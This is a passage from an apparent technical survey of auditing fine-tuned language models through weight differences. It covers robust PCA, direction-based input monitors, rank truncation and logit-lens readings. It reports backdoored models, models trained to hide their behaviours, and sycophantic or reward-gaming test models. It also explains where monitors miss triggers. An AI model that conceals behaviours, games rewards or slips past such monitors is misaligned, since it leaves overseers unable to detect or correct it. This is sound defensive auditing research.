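Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a recovery result that doesn't assume the sparse part's nonzero entries are in random positions. They define one quantity, ξ, that is small when the low-rank part has spread-out directions, and another, μ (different from the μ above), that is small when no row or column of the sparse part has many nonzero entries. Recovery is exact for a range of λ if μξ is below 1/6.

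This condition excludes the edits an auditor would most like to find in S. If S changes k entries of one column, its μ is at least √k. In a 1000×1000 matrix, ξ is at least 1/√1000, even for the most spread-out direction. So the product μξ can be below 1/6 only if k is at most 27. Rewriting a neuron changes all 1000 entries of its column, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### A rewritten neuron fits both parts

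If an edit changes every entry of one neuron's column in an MLP output matrix by the same amount, the change has rank one and is also confined to a single column. With 1000 rows and λ = 1/√1000, assigning the change to L or to S adds the same amount to the objective, √1000 ≈ 31.6 per unit of change in each entry. Splitting the whole column between L and S in any proportion also gives the same total, so the minimization has no unique solution.

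The penalties for putting a column in S and in L are exactly equal only if the matrix is square and the changes in the column are all the same size. If the changes follow a bell curve with the same total squared size, the penalty in S falls to about 25, while the penalty in L stays at 31.6. The shape of the matrix has a larger effect. MLP output matrices usually have more columns than rows, because there are more neurons than residual-stream coordinates. In a 1000×4000 matrix, λ is 1/√4000, and a column of equal changes has a penalty of 15.8 in S and 31.6 in L.

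Embedding tables are even more lopsided. Gemma 3 270M, the model Bulut used, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens and a hidden size of 640. The penalty for changing every entry of one token's row by 1 is 25.3 in L and 1.25 in S. An edit to a token row should therefore go to S, even though it is also rank one.

An auditor interested in neurons can replace ‖S‖₁ in the penalty with a constant γ times the sum of the lengths of the columns of S. The survey *Low-Rank Modeling and Its Applications in Image Analysis* (2014) lists a method of this kind under the name outlier pursuit. In the 1000×1000 example, the rewritten column adds 31.6γ to the penalty if placed in S, and the dense rank-one change adds 31,623γ. Any γ between about 0.032 and 1 puts the column in S and the dense change in L. For matrices that read from the residual stream, and for the embedding table, the penalty should sum row lengths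 instead, because the units are rows.

Column-wise sparsity also depends less on the choice of coordinates than entry-wise sparsity does. Rotations preserve rank but can destroy entry-wise sparsity. For example, changing a single weight in a 1000×1000 matrix by 30 incurs a penalty of 0.95 in S or 30 in L. A random rotation of the output coordinates spreads the change over the whole column, which raises the penalty in S to about 24. Rotating the input coordinates too makes the change dense and raises the penalty in S to about 600. The penalty in L is still 30, so the change now belongs in L.

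The MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons are not arbitrary axes like those of the residual stream. This makes a column-wise S easier to interpret than an entry-wise one. However, a column-wise S would miss a single altered weight if ordinary training had changed the rest of that column by a similar total amount.

### How a solver reaches the answer

Candès and colleagues solve the problem by updating L and S in turn. A third matrix, Y, accumulates the mismatch between ΔW and L + S, and a number ρ controls the size of the steps. S and Y start at zero, and each pass has three steps:

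1. Compute the SVD of ΔW − S + Y/ρ. Subtract 1/ρ from every singular value, replace negative results with zero, and put the pieces back together to get L.
2. Compute ΔW − L + Y/ρ. Move every entry towards zero by λ/ρ, and set any entry smaller than that to zero. The result is S.
3. Add ρ(ΔW − L − S) to Y.

The passes continue until L + S matches ΔW to within one part in ten million. The 2009 preprint misprints both thresholds and a sign in these steps. *SALAAD* (Ma, Bal and colleagues, 2026) gives them correctly.

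For example, suppose every entry of a 1000×1000 ΔW is 0.2, and then add 30 to one of them. The nonzero singular values are about 200 and 30. Candès and colleagues set 1/ρ to four times the average absolute entry, so 1/ρ is 0.8 here and λ/ρ is about 0.025.

In the first pass, the singular values shrink to about 199.2 and 29.2, so L still contains most of the extra weight. The mismatch is about 0.0008 at an ordinary entry and 0.8 at the altered one. Shrinking each mismatch toward zero by 0.025 leaves only the altered entry nonzero, and S holds 0.77 there.

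The next SVD works on a matrix without that 0.77, so the weaker singular value falls further. Y adds back the 0.8 that shrinkage removed from the strong direction, whose singular value returns to 200. S gains about 0.77 in each pass, so after about 39 passes it contains the full 30, and L contains only the widespread change.

Almost all the computing time goes into the SVDs. Ma and colleagues estimate that a full SVD of an 8192×8192 matrix takes about 6.6 × 10¹² operations. At that rate, fifty passes over the 560 weight matrices of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would take roughly 2 × 10¹⁷. An auditor could run that many operations for one suspect model, but screening thousands would take a lot of computing time. In *HASSLE-free*, Makni, Behdin and colleagues (2025) consider the classical solvers impractical for the largest language models, where a single matrix can have more than 800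 million entries.

### Fixing the rank and the number of entries

In a variant that takes less compute, the auditor fixes the rank r of L and the number k of nonzero entries in S in advance, then minimises the squared size of ΔW − L − S. Each pass sets L to the r strongest singular directions of ΔW − S, then sets S to the k largest entries of ΔW − L. Makni and colleagues describe these two updates as the data-free case of their compression method. Neither update shrinks the values it keeps, and whatever doesn't fit into either part stays in a remainder.

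This problem is not convex, so the result can depend on the starting point. Suppose ΔW contains a widespread direction of strength 200, with entries of 0.2, and a rewritten column of strength 300, with entries of about 9.5 and random signs. The auditor allows one direction and 1000 entries. If the solver begins with the SVD, L captures the column because it is stronger. S then holds only 1000 small entries of the widespread direction, and later passes do not recover the rest, which is almost all of it. If the solver begins with the largest entries, S captures the column and L captures the widespread direction, with no remainder. Trying both orders and comparing the remainders is an easy precaution.

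Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024), in *CURATRON*, use a related alternating method to clean corrupted human-preference data. They cite an earlier proof that it converges quickly under strict conditions, including that each row and column of S has fewer than n/(512μ²r) nonzero entries. For a 4096×4096 matrix with perfectly spread directions (μ = 1), that allows at most seven entries per row or column at rank 1, and none from rank 8 upwards. The method may well work outside this range, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will for a real weight difference.

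The right rank is also hard to choose. *Not All Task Vectors Need Equal Rank* (2026), a paper on merging fine-tuned models, argues that a single fixed rank gives compact updates more capacity than they need and represents diffuse ones poorly. Bulut's results suggest that the problem affects audits too. In three of the updates used to develop the method, the 16 strongest directions held only 15–19% of the squared size of the change to the median layer's MLP output matrix. The backdoor in these experiments replaced ".test" with ".invalid" in web addresses, and the strongest directions revealed both words in only 10 of 17 backdoored development models. Increasing the rank would include more of the change, but it would also let more rewritten neurons into L, since each adds only one to the rank.

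### Real differences need a third term

The original program requires L + S to equal ΔW exactly, so any noise has to go into L or S. Either choice gives a similar objective value. For a 1000×1000 matrix of random numbers with variance 1, the value is about 26,800 with everything in L and about 25,200 with everything in S. The minimum is a mixture in which L has high rank and S has many nonzero entries.

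Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied robust PCA to the full weights of two ordinary Llama models. In the 1B model, reaching 99.9% of L's total singular value took 48% of the possible directions, and 32% of the entries of S were nonzero. In the 3B model, the figures were 55% and 18%. An L and S that large would be useless as a list of suspicious changes.

They also tested weights they had built as the sum of a low-rank and a sparse matrix. On average, the true low-rank part used 23% of the directions and robust PCA returned 25%, while the true sparse part used 6% of the entries and robust PCA returned 3%. So the method came close to the overall rank and density when the structure existed, but these averages do not show whether it found the right entries.

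Both tests used full weights instead of differences. A fine-tuning difference has a long tail of weak directions and some rounding error, so it is not exactly low-rank plus sparse either. Candès and colleagues suggested adding a small dense term to the model. One way to do this is to minimise

‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁ + (1/2t)‖ΔW − L − S‖²,

where the last term is the squared size of the remainder and t controls how much the program leaves there. Singular values have to exceed about t to enter L, and entries have to exceed λt to enter S.

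The usual λ may then be too low. Noise of variance 1 in a 1000×1000 matrix has a largest singular value of about 63, so t must be about 63 to keep the noise out of L. With λ = 1/√1000, the threshold for S is about 2. About 4.6% of the noise entries are larger than that, so about 45,000 of them would end up in S. The largest is about 4.9, so keeping them all out requires a λ of about 0.077.

But at that λ, the penalty for the rewritten column from the earlier example is 77 in S and 31.6 in L, so the column moves to L. A value of λ that cleans up S can therefore also remove an edited neuron from it. Candès and colleagues treat their recommended λ as a rule of thumb for practical data and suggest raising it if S is known to be very sparse. An auditor should run the split at several values of λ and note which changes move between L and S. A column-wise penalty also helps, because the noise in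 a column has a predictable total length that a single edited neuron can exceed.

Rounding to bf16 creates another problem for an entry-wise S, because the rounding steps are larger for larger weights. If a tiny update moves a weight of 1.5 to the next bf16 value, the published difference is 64 times larger than for a one-step move near 0.02. S may then be full of the base model's largest weights, even though fine-tuning didn't single them out. Before interpreting an isolated entry, an auditor should check that it moved by more than one or two rounding steps.

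### Directions hidden behind sparse changes

A plain SVD might reveal a strong direction even without the split. *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference* analyses how strong the direction has to be, using a large symmetric matrix that contains a random sparse part and a single hidden direction of strength θ. It finds two thresholds. The hidden direction produces an eigenvalue separate from the bulk above one threshold, but the top eigenvector begins to align with the hidden direction only above the other.

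With ordinary dense noise, the hidden direction becomes visible at the same threshold where it produces the top eigenvalue. These two thresholds can differ when the sparse entries have a nonzero average, because the sparse part then produces a large eigenvalue of its own. For example, if every row has exactly four sparse entries of 1, that eigenvalue is 4. Standard formulas then give a threshold of about 1.15 for the hidden direction to become visible and 2.67 for it to overtake the sparse part. Between these thresholds, the second eigenvector carries information about the hidden direction, but the top one does not.

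A real ΔW is neither symmetric nor random, so these numbers do not transfer directly. Still, the result is a good reason to look beyond the top direction, or to remove sparse outliers before computing the SVD, although removing the wrong entries could also distort the direction.

### Robust PCA on fine-tuning updates

Nikdan, Tabesh and colleagues (2024), in *RoSA*, applied robust PCA to a real fine-tuning difference, though their aim was more efficient training. They fully fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on the GSM8K mathematics problems and took the weight difference for one attention value matrix. Their solver, GreBsmo, needs the rank of the low-rank part and the density of the sparse part to be set in advance. They varied both and measured the size of the remainder.

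Nikdan and colleagues found that combining a low-rank part with a sparse part left a smaller error than either part alone, for the same number of stored values. They tested this on only one matrix and plotted the errors without giving the numbers. The better fit also doesn't establish that the sparse part is a separate mechanism, because any long-tailed matrix has some entries that a few directions fit badly, and storing those entries will reduce the error.

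A second experiment gives somewhat better evidence that the sparse positions matter. Nikdan and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter together with a sparse adapter, which can change only certain entries of a weight matrix, and compared several ways of choosing those entries. The model scored 33.7% on GSM8K when they chose the entries using the sparse part of a robust PCA of the full fine-tuning difference, and 30.3% when they chose them at random. The test has about 1,320 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the 3.4-point gap is suggestive but not conclusive.

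That choice requires a finished full fine-tune, so it can't be used to save training compute. The practical version of RoSA trains a low-rank adapter briefly and then picks the entries with the largest gradients. With about 80 million trainable parameters, it scored 32.2% on GSM8K after one pass through the data, compared with 29.6% for LoRA, 21.9% for a sparse adapter alone and 32.3% for full fine-tuning. It had no consistent advantage over LoRA on general instruction data, which Nikdan and colleagues attribute to the simpler task. If they are right, the sparse part of an ordinary instruction fine-tune may be less informative.

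The entries that RoSA chose were far from randomly placed. At a density of 0.6%, between 41% and 49% of the rows or columns in a typical matrix, whichever were more often empty, contained no chosen entry. Random placement at that density would put about 25 entries in each row of a 4096×4096 matrix and leave almost no row empty. RoSA chose the entries using gradients, not by splitting a difference, but they suggest that fine-tuning concentrates on particular rows and columns, a pattern for which the exact-recovery theorem gives no guarantee.

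Later work on language models has mostly used the split for compression. Makni and colleagues approximate the full weights of Llama 3 8B with a rank-64 matrix plus a sparse one that keeps at most two of every four consecutive weights. The sparse part can therefore hold half the matrix, which is too much to treat as a list of outliers. Their method measures errors in the layer's outputs on sample text, so rare inputs count for less. This is sensible for compression, but an auditor should probably avoid it, because ordinary text would seldom contain the trigger and the method could discard the change that responds to it. Ma and colleagues found so little low-rank-plus-sparse structure in ordinary weights that they train models to have it from the start.

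As of early December 2026, no published audit appears to have used the full split to look for a backdoor or another hidden change. Petrowitsch and colleagues extract a few directions per layer, which covers only the low-rank part. Bulut's summary covers both parts but does not separate them.

### Where each kind of change should land

Two studies of models that process both images and text give some evidence about backdoors in the low-rank part. *ProjLens* (2026) examines backdoors in the projector, the small network that passes image features to the language model. It subtracts the clean projector's weights from the backdoored one's and finds that removing a single singular direction often weakens the backdoor considerably. The paper also describes the difference as visibly sparse, but does not split it into low-rank and sparse parts.

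*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares the weight differences left by backdoored and harmless fine-tuning. Most of the main directions in the two differences were within 30 degrees of each other, but a few in the backdoored model were nearly at right angles to all the harmless ones. The backdoor replaced a few directions that would otherwise have served the ordinary task, without adding rank or total size. If language models behave the same way, a backdoor would be part of L but would not make L look unusual, and an auditor would need clean reference fine-tunes to tell which directions are out of place.

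The table below combines this evidence with the calculations above. It also includes factual edits, which change a single stored fact. Some well-known editing methods make these edits by adding a rank-one matrix to one layer's MLP output matrix. All the entries are predictions, and nobody seems to have tested them by running robust PCA on models with known edits.

| Change | Predicted place | Reason | What could alter the result |
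|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a LoRA adapter | L | The whole difference is low-rank by construction | S is nearly empty, so the split does not separate the backdoor from the adapter's ordinary changes |
| Backdoor from full fine-tuning | Mostly L | Repeated triggers and payloads should produce shared directions | A weak backdoor may fall below the cutoff and stay in the remainder |
| Edit to one neuron's output | S with a column-wise penalty; uncertain with an entry-wise one | The change is both rank one and confined to one column | In an entry-wise split, a square matrix produces a near-tie, and a higher λ moves the edit to L |
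| Edit to one token's embedding row | S | The table has far more rows than columns, so a single row is cheap in S | Ordinary fine-tuning may change other token rows just as much |
| Factual edit | L, in one layer | The change is rank one and usually involves many neurons | If a few neurons dominate the edit, it may go to S |

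## Using the strongest directions to flag inputs and isolate behaviours

The strongest directions of ΔW can be useful even without fully splitting it into low-rank and sparse parts. An auditor can monitor a running model and flag any input that moves its activations unusually far along one of these directions. The auditor can also keep only the strongest direction of each matrix's ΔW and question the resulting model.

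### Safety training acts on a few directions

The monitoring approach grew out of research on how models learn to refuse. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built an artificial language in which each input combines a task with something to perform it on. Some combinations counted as unsafe, just as designing a bomb is unsafe but designing a bicycle isn't. They trained a small transformer to follow all the instructions, then fine-tuned it to answer unsafe ones with an empty response.

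They then took the difference that safety training made to an MLP reader matrix in one of the last layers. For each of the 15 strongest directions in this difference, they computed σᵢvᵢᵀa, where a is the vector entering the matrix, scaled to length 1. This measures how strongly an input activates that direction. Unsafe inputs activated a few directions strongly, while safe inputs gave values close to zero. The change therefore acted almost entirely on the inputs that the training had targeted.

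Jain and colleagues also tested the effect of the change by adding different multiples of ΔW to the earlier model. Adding more than the full difference made one model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around refusals, without changing its performance on safe inputs. But the jailbreaks that did succeed barely activated the strong directions, so a monitor that relied on those directions would have classified these jailbreaks as safe.

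Most of this evidence comes from the small model. The same group confirmed that the activations of safe and unsafe inputs separate in the later layers of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B.

### How the monitor works

Jain and colleagues knew which behaviour they were looking for. Zhong and Raghunathan extended the idea to behaviours that nobody has identified in advance. They use the two writer matrices in each layer, the attention output projection and the MLP down projection. The procedure has four steps:

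1. Compute the SVD of ΔW for both matrices and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each, which gives 40 directions per layer.
2. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. After each layer, compute the cosine between the residual-stream vector at every token and each of that layer's directions. Record the lowest and highest cosine for each direction.
3. Do the same for each new input, and flag it if any token falls outside a recorded range by more than 0.01.
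4. Widen the range to include the new values, and continue.

The monitor checks both ends of each range, so the arbitrary sign of a direction doesn't matter. Zhong and Raghunathan keep separate ranges for the user's text and the model's, because the model reacts differently to the two. They also skip the last three layers to avoid numerical problems.

The cosine reflects everything in the residual stream, including what the base model would have written there anyway. If ordinary text already varies widely along a direction, a triggered prompt may fall within that range.

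Once the fourth step has widened the range to include a triggered prompt, the monitor may not flag the same trigger again. The detection rates below therefore apply to the first time the monitor encounters a trigger, and an operator would need to investigate each flagged input before adding it to the range.

### How many inputs the monitor needs

Zhong and Raghunathan prove a limit on false alarms. Suppose the monitor has processed n − 1 ordinary inputs and one more arrives from the same source. On a given direction, the new input can go above the range only if its highest cosine is the highest among all n inputs. If the inputs are interchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest cosine, so the probability is 1/n. The same reasoning applies to the lowest cosine, so one direction causes a false alarm with probability at most 2/n.

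The probability that at least one of t directions causes a false alarm is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities:

P(false alarm) ≤ 2t/n.

A model with 32 layers has 32 × 40 = 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 1%, even if the directions are correlated, takes 2 × 1,280 / 0.01 = 256,000 inputs. Skipping three layers reduces this to 232,000, but keeping two ranges per direction doubles that to 464,000.

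In practice, the monitor needed far fewer inputs than the bound would imply. The backdoor experiments used 50,000 conversations, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, and kept the last tenth to measure false alarms. After 45,000 inputs the bound is about 10%, but the measured rates were below 1%. The bound adds up false alarms across directions as if each came from a different input, but one odd input probably breaks the record on many directions at once. In a longer run on Llama 3.1 8B, the false alarm rate after n inputs stayed roughly between 200/n and 500/n, which reaches 1% after 20,000 to 50,000 inputs.

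The guarantee depends on new inputs resembling the old ones. If a service gains users who write in another language, false alarms could rise until the ranges adjust. The bound also doesn't ensure that a real trigger will fall outside the range.

### Detecting triggered prompts

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. They trained the full fine-tunes themselves and took the others from earlier work. One group came from poisoned reinforcement learning, in which an attacker corrupts the human feedback used to train the model. The table gives the shares of triggered prompts that the monitor had flagged before the model began to answer and by the end of the answer.

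| Training | Trigger | Flagged before answer | Flagged by end | False alarms on chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27.27% | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A phrase giving the year as 2024 | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | A phrase about discussing OpenAI | 96.97% | 100% | 0.20% |
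| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.06% | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | One rare string | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% |

The result was weak for the LoRA model that responds to any one of three trigger words. Two of the words were "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that these conversations had already widened the ranges. To test this, they trained a replacement model with three rare trigger words. The share flagged before the answer rose to 52.53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only to 69.70%, equivalent to three more prompts out of 99. Common trigger words therefore explain at most part of the weak result.

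The monitor can still work when a model has several triggers. In the full fine-tunes that responded to either of two words, every miss came from checkpoints saved in the first 200 training steps. The backdoor had fully formed by about step 250, and the monitor flagged every triggered prompt in all nine later checkpoints.

However, the full fine-tunes were a favourable test. Each model trained on only 1,252 examples, about half of which contained the trigger, so the backdoor probably accounted for much of ΔW. A supplier who hid a few poisoned examples in a large ordinary dataset would leave a weaker signal. Detection also depended on training quality. In an earlier set of full fine-tunes, which were trained on a poorer dataset and often produced incoherent text, the monitor flagged only 56% to 99% of triggered prompts by the end of the answer, depending on the type of trigger.

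The results on models from poisoned reinforcement learning are more convincing evidence. Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted the weights of the original Llama 2 base model, so the difference contained changes from safety training as well as the backdoor. The monitor still flagged nearly every triggered prompt.

In one of these models, the twelfth-strongest direction in one matrix cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. An auditor who kept only the top few directions would have missed it.

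### Comparison with other detectors

The same five models allow a comparison with two other detectors. BEAT, a black-box method, appends the suspect text to a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing. The other runs both the base and fine-tuned models and measures how much their middle-layer activations differ. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their own monitor with the strongest directions of the fine-tuned weights, without subtracting the base weights.

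The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that each method detected before the answer began, with the approximate false-alarm rate in the heading.

| Model | ΔW directions (under 2%) | Activation difference (2%) | BEAT (2%) | BEAT (10%) | No subtraction (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 63.6 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 100 | 96.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 11.5 | 32.0 | 97.8 | 41.2 |
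| 4 | 100 | 51.8 | 2.9 | 26.8 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 100 | 19.8 | 8.0 | 43.5 | 100 |

BEAT did poorly because some harmless text has the same effect as a trigger. If a harmful request ends with an instruction to summarise the passage above, the model may write a harmless summary instead of refusing. BEAT had done better in its original evaluation, which measured false alarms on 100 short prompts.

Another weakness of the activation difference is that it raised false alarms on 39% to 85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger, because safety training also changes how a model processes harmful requests. Unlike a single number for the size of the change, separate directions can distinguish a backdoor from safety training, at least when the two changes don't share the same directions.

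Subtracting the base model's weights mattered a great deal for three of the five models. Without this step, the monitor flagged 6.7% of triggered prompts in model 1 and almost 10% of ordinary ones, which is no better than chance. A backdoor can be too weak to stand out in the full weights, but it is unclear why the method still worked perfectly on models 2 and 5 without subtraction.

### Detecting topics that a model has unlearned

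Unlearning has no trigger phrase, but questions about the removed topic should activate the weight change much as a trigger would. Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated the monitor on conversations that excluded the topic, then tested it on questions about the topic.

| Model | What training removed | Flagged before answer | Flagged by end | False alarms on chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | Knowledge of the Harry Potter books | 86.00% | 91.00% | 1.79% |
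| Zephyr-RMU | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge | 34.17% | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Circuit Breaker | Willingness to produce harmful content | 89.17% | 95.42% | 0.90% |

The monitor therefore missed almost two-thirds of the questions for Zephyr-RMU. It also had an advantage that a real operator wouldn't have, because filtering a topic out of the calibration data requires knowing the topic.

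Zhong and Raghunathan ran a second test without this advantage. They calibrated on unfiltered conversations and looked at the ones that set the highest and lowest value on each direction. For the first model, 1.8% of these contained the words "Harry Potter", compared with 0.1% or less for five other models. An auditor reading them might have noticed the theme without knowing what to look for.

The directions might flag the right questions only because they respond to the topic. To test whether they also help cause the behaviour, Zhong and Raghunathan intervened on them while the models were running. This partly restored the suppressed behaviour in Zephyr-RMU and Circuit Breaker, which is evidence that the directions help cause the suppression. The intervention mostly failed on the Harry Potter model, which continued to give wrong facts about the books, although the monitor detected that topic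 well.

### Auditing released models

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method on three widely used models whose hidden behaviours, if any, were unknown: the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same million conversations through each model. For each end of every direction, they took ten of the 30 most extreme conversations and had GPT-5.1 describe in at most ten words what they had in common. They then searched the descriptions for keywords.

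Descriptions of the directions mentioned emoji 26 times for Qwen, once for OLMo and twice for Llama. Qwen also used emoji most often when Zhong and Raghunathan gave each model 50 prompts that suited one. It used them in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. Only Qwen had directions related to politics. All three models had a few related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, so their training data may have included examples of this task.

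OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check some of these findings. They classified samples from the supervised and preference training data by topic.

| Topic | Share of supervised data | Share of preference data | Descriptions mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.74% | 4.84% | 15 |
| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
| Translation | 5.57% | 7.30% | 37 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |
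| Refusals | 1.13% | 0.47% | 16 |
| Poems | 0.97% | 1.27% | 3 |
| Midjourney | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Emoji | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1 |
| Chinese ideology | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0 |

The data did include Midjourney examples, though only about one in a thousand. But overall, a topic's share of the data only loosely matches its number of descriptions. When the two shares are averaged, the rank correlation is about 0.5, which could easily be chance with nine topics. Politics had a fair amount of data but no descriptions.

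Zhong and Raghunathan reply that training on a topic doesn't always change behaviour. OLMo's training data included plenty of mathematics, for example, but the model scored only 8.5% on GSM8K. Their reply is reasonable, but it means a mismatch with the data can't be used as evidence against the method. They recommend testing the model's behaviour instead, as they did with emoji.

The descriptions are also a noisy way to interpret a direction. At one end of a Llama direction, two of the ten extreme conversations were about Chinese politics and the other eight about unrelated subjects such as programming and Japanese grammar. The short description omitted politics. The word "multilingual" appeared in 47% to 67% of all descriptions, so many of them probably reflect the variety of the conversations more than the fine-tuning.

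### The monitor scores inputs rather than models

The monitor can't flag a behaviour that never occurs in the traffic. If none of the million conversations contained a backdoor's trigger, the audit of OLMo, Qwen and Llama could not have found the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues make the same point and note that the monitor scores inputs, not models. It can protect a service in use, but the absence of flags is weak evidence that a checkpoint is clean. Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid the need for traffic by translating the directions into words.

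In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the singular directions to identify whole checkpoints that had learned to comply with harmful requests. The directions achieved an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.66 in four settings. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The overall size of the update did better in every setting, and a comparison with reference fine-tunes of known purpose did far better.

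This wasn't quite a test of the original method. Bao and colleagues' adapters changed only the query and value matrices, which read from the residual stream, while Zhong and Raghunathan take their directions from matrices that write to it. The models also had no backdoors. Still, the result gives no reason to think that the directions alone can separate harmful checkpoints from harmless ones.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

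An auditor can avoid the need for triggered inputs by changing the model instead. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* replaces each ΔW with its strongest piece,

ΔW → σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ,

and adds the result back to the base. The hope is that this "rank truncation" keeps a hidden behaviour but removes the training that taught the model to conceal it. The auditor can then simply ask the model about itself.

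The test models came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Its main set has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and there are also versions based on Qwen 3 14B. Some behaviours, such as flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong, are obvious in most conversations. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

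Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having the behaviour. Both methods used a rank-64 LoRA adapter.

Many of these models readily admitted their behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected confessions, rewrote them to remove the revealing parts, and trained a second adapter on the results while the first stayed frozen. For half the models they used ordinary supervised training. For the rest they used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. The final difference is the sum of the two adapters:

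ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂,

where the first product carries the behaviour and the second carries the training against confession.

Truncation could separate a behaviour from the training that conceals it if the behaviour is stronger. Suppose that in some matrix the behaviour adds one direction of strength 10 and the training against confession adds one of strength 4. Their input directions are at right angles, and so are their output directions. The SVD returns the two separately, and truncation keeps the behaviour and removes the concealment. If the strengths were reversed, truncation would remove the behaviour instead. If they were equal, the SVD could return a mixture, as it did for the two overlapping changes of strength 200 in the robust PCA example. Training does not guarantee that the behaviour will be stronger or that the directions will be at right angles.

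In one of the Qwen adapters, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the strongest direction held at least half of those matrices' energy. That makes it more plausible that one direction could carry a behaviour, but doesn't show which adapter the direction came from.

### What truncation recovered

In an early round of tests, each truncated model answered 15 general prompts about any unusual habits it had. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right. Over nine repetitions, the success rate was 85–98% for models trained on documents and 18–38% for models trained on conversations.

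For example, the model that favours Anthropic researchers gave a vague answer about hedging on controversial topics when it had its full adapter. After truncation, it said it might be too agreeable with users who had certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by claiming to be an AI researcher.

For comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the full models. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied passages for the model to continue. On the models trained on documents, the same tool reached 82.6–86.6%. Truncation did somewhat better on the easier models, but the comparison isn't exact because the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5 may be better at guessing.

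The low scores on the other models may reflect the questions more than the directions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before any training against confession, models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests and models trained on conversations in about 9%. Even if truncation removed the second adapter perfectly, most models trained on conversations would still be unable or unwilling to describe their behaviour. Measuring how often the truncated models show the behaviour would be a more direct test.

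Some evidence also suggested that the directions were harder to separate in these models, whose matrices had higher stable ranks. Truncation did well on obvious behaviours, such as deferring to users. It did worst on some that depend on context, such as hiding messages in synthetic training data or building loopholes into reward functions.

Truncation makes the whole fine-tune weaker, and that alone might disrupt the training against confession. High success on the document-trained models therefore doesn't prove that the strongest direction encodes the behaviour and the weaker ones the concealment. An auditor could test this by scaling the full adapter down to the same overall size as the truncated one and asking the same questions.

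The paper also offers a black-box alternative that exaggerates the differences between the fine-tuned model's next-token scores and a reference model's. This method can work without the base model. It performed as well as truncation on this benchmark, so access to the weights gave no clear advantage over access to the models' outputs.

AuditBench suits truncation because each model has one main behaviour and uses LoRA. A brief test went less well on a model trained to exploit 52 known biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training. The investigator identified none of the biases with one direction per matrix, and three with either two or three directions. With three directions, it also recognised that the biases related to reward models.

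Full fine-tunes may need many more directions. Keeping one direction would discard at least 90% of the energy in Altaf's ordinary updates, and an auditor would have no obvious place to stop adding directions.

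## Naming the hidden behaviour from what the change writes

Questioning a truncated model works only if the model can describe its own behaviour. An auditor can instead translate the strongest directions of ΔW into words. The output directions of a writer matrix are residual-stream vectors, which the model's output layer already converts into scores for every token. If fine-tuning taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" should score high on one of these directions. This method needs no trigger or training data and, unlike the monitor, no traffic.

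### From a direction to a list of tokens

At the end of a transformer, a normalisation step rescales the residual stream, and an output matrix E, with one row per token, turns it into one score per token. The logit lens applies these two steps to a vector from an earlier layer, as if it had already reached the end. For an output direction u of ΔW, the scores are, up to a constant factor,

s(u) = E(g ⊙ u),

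where g holds the normalisation step's learned scaling for each coordinate and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A token scores high if its row of E points in nearly the same direction as the rescaled u. Because the sign of u is arbitrary, the auditor has to score both u and −u, which gives two ranked lists per direction.

The words a weight change writes don't always reveal what the fine-tune was for. Bulut describes a study by Dar and colleagues, who took a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to classify sentiment and projected its weight changes onto the vocabulary. Sentiment words appeared for the reader matrices but not for the writer matrices. This may be because a classifier has to recognise sentiment rather than write about it.

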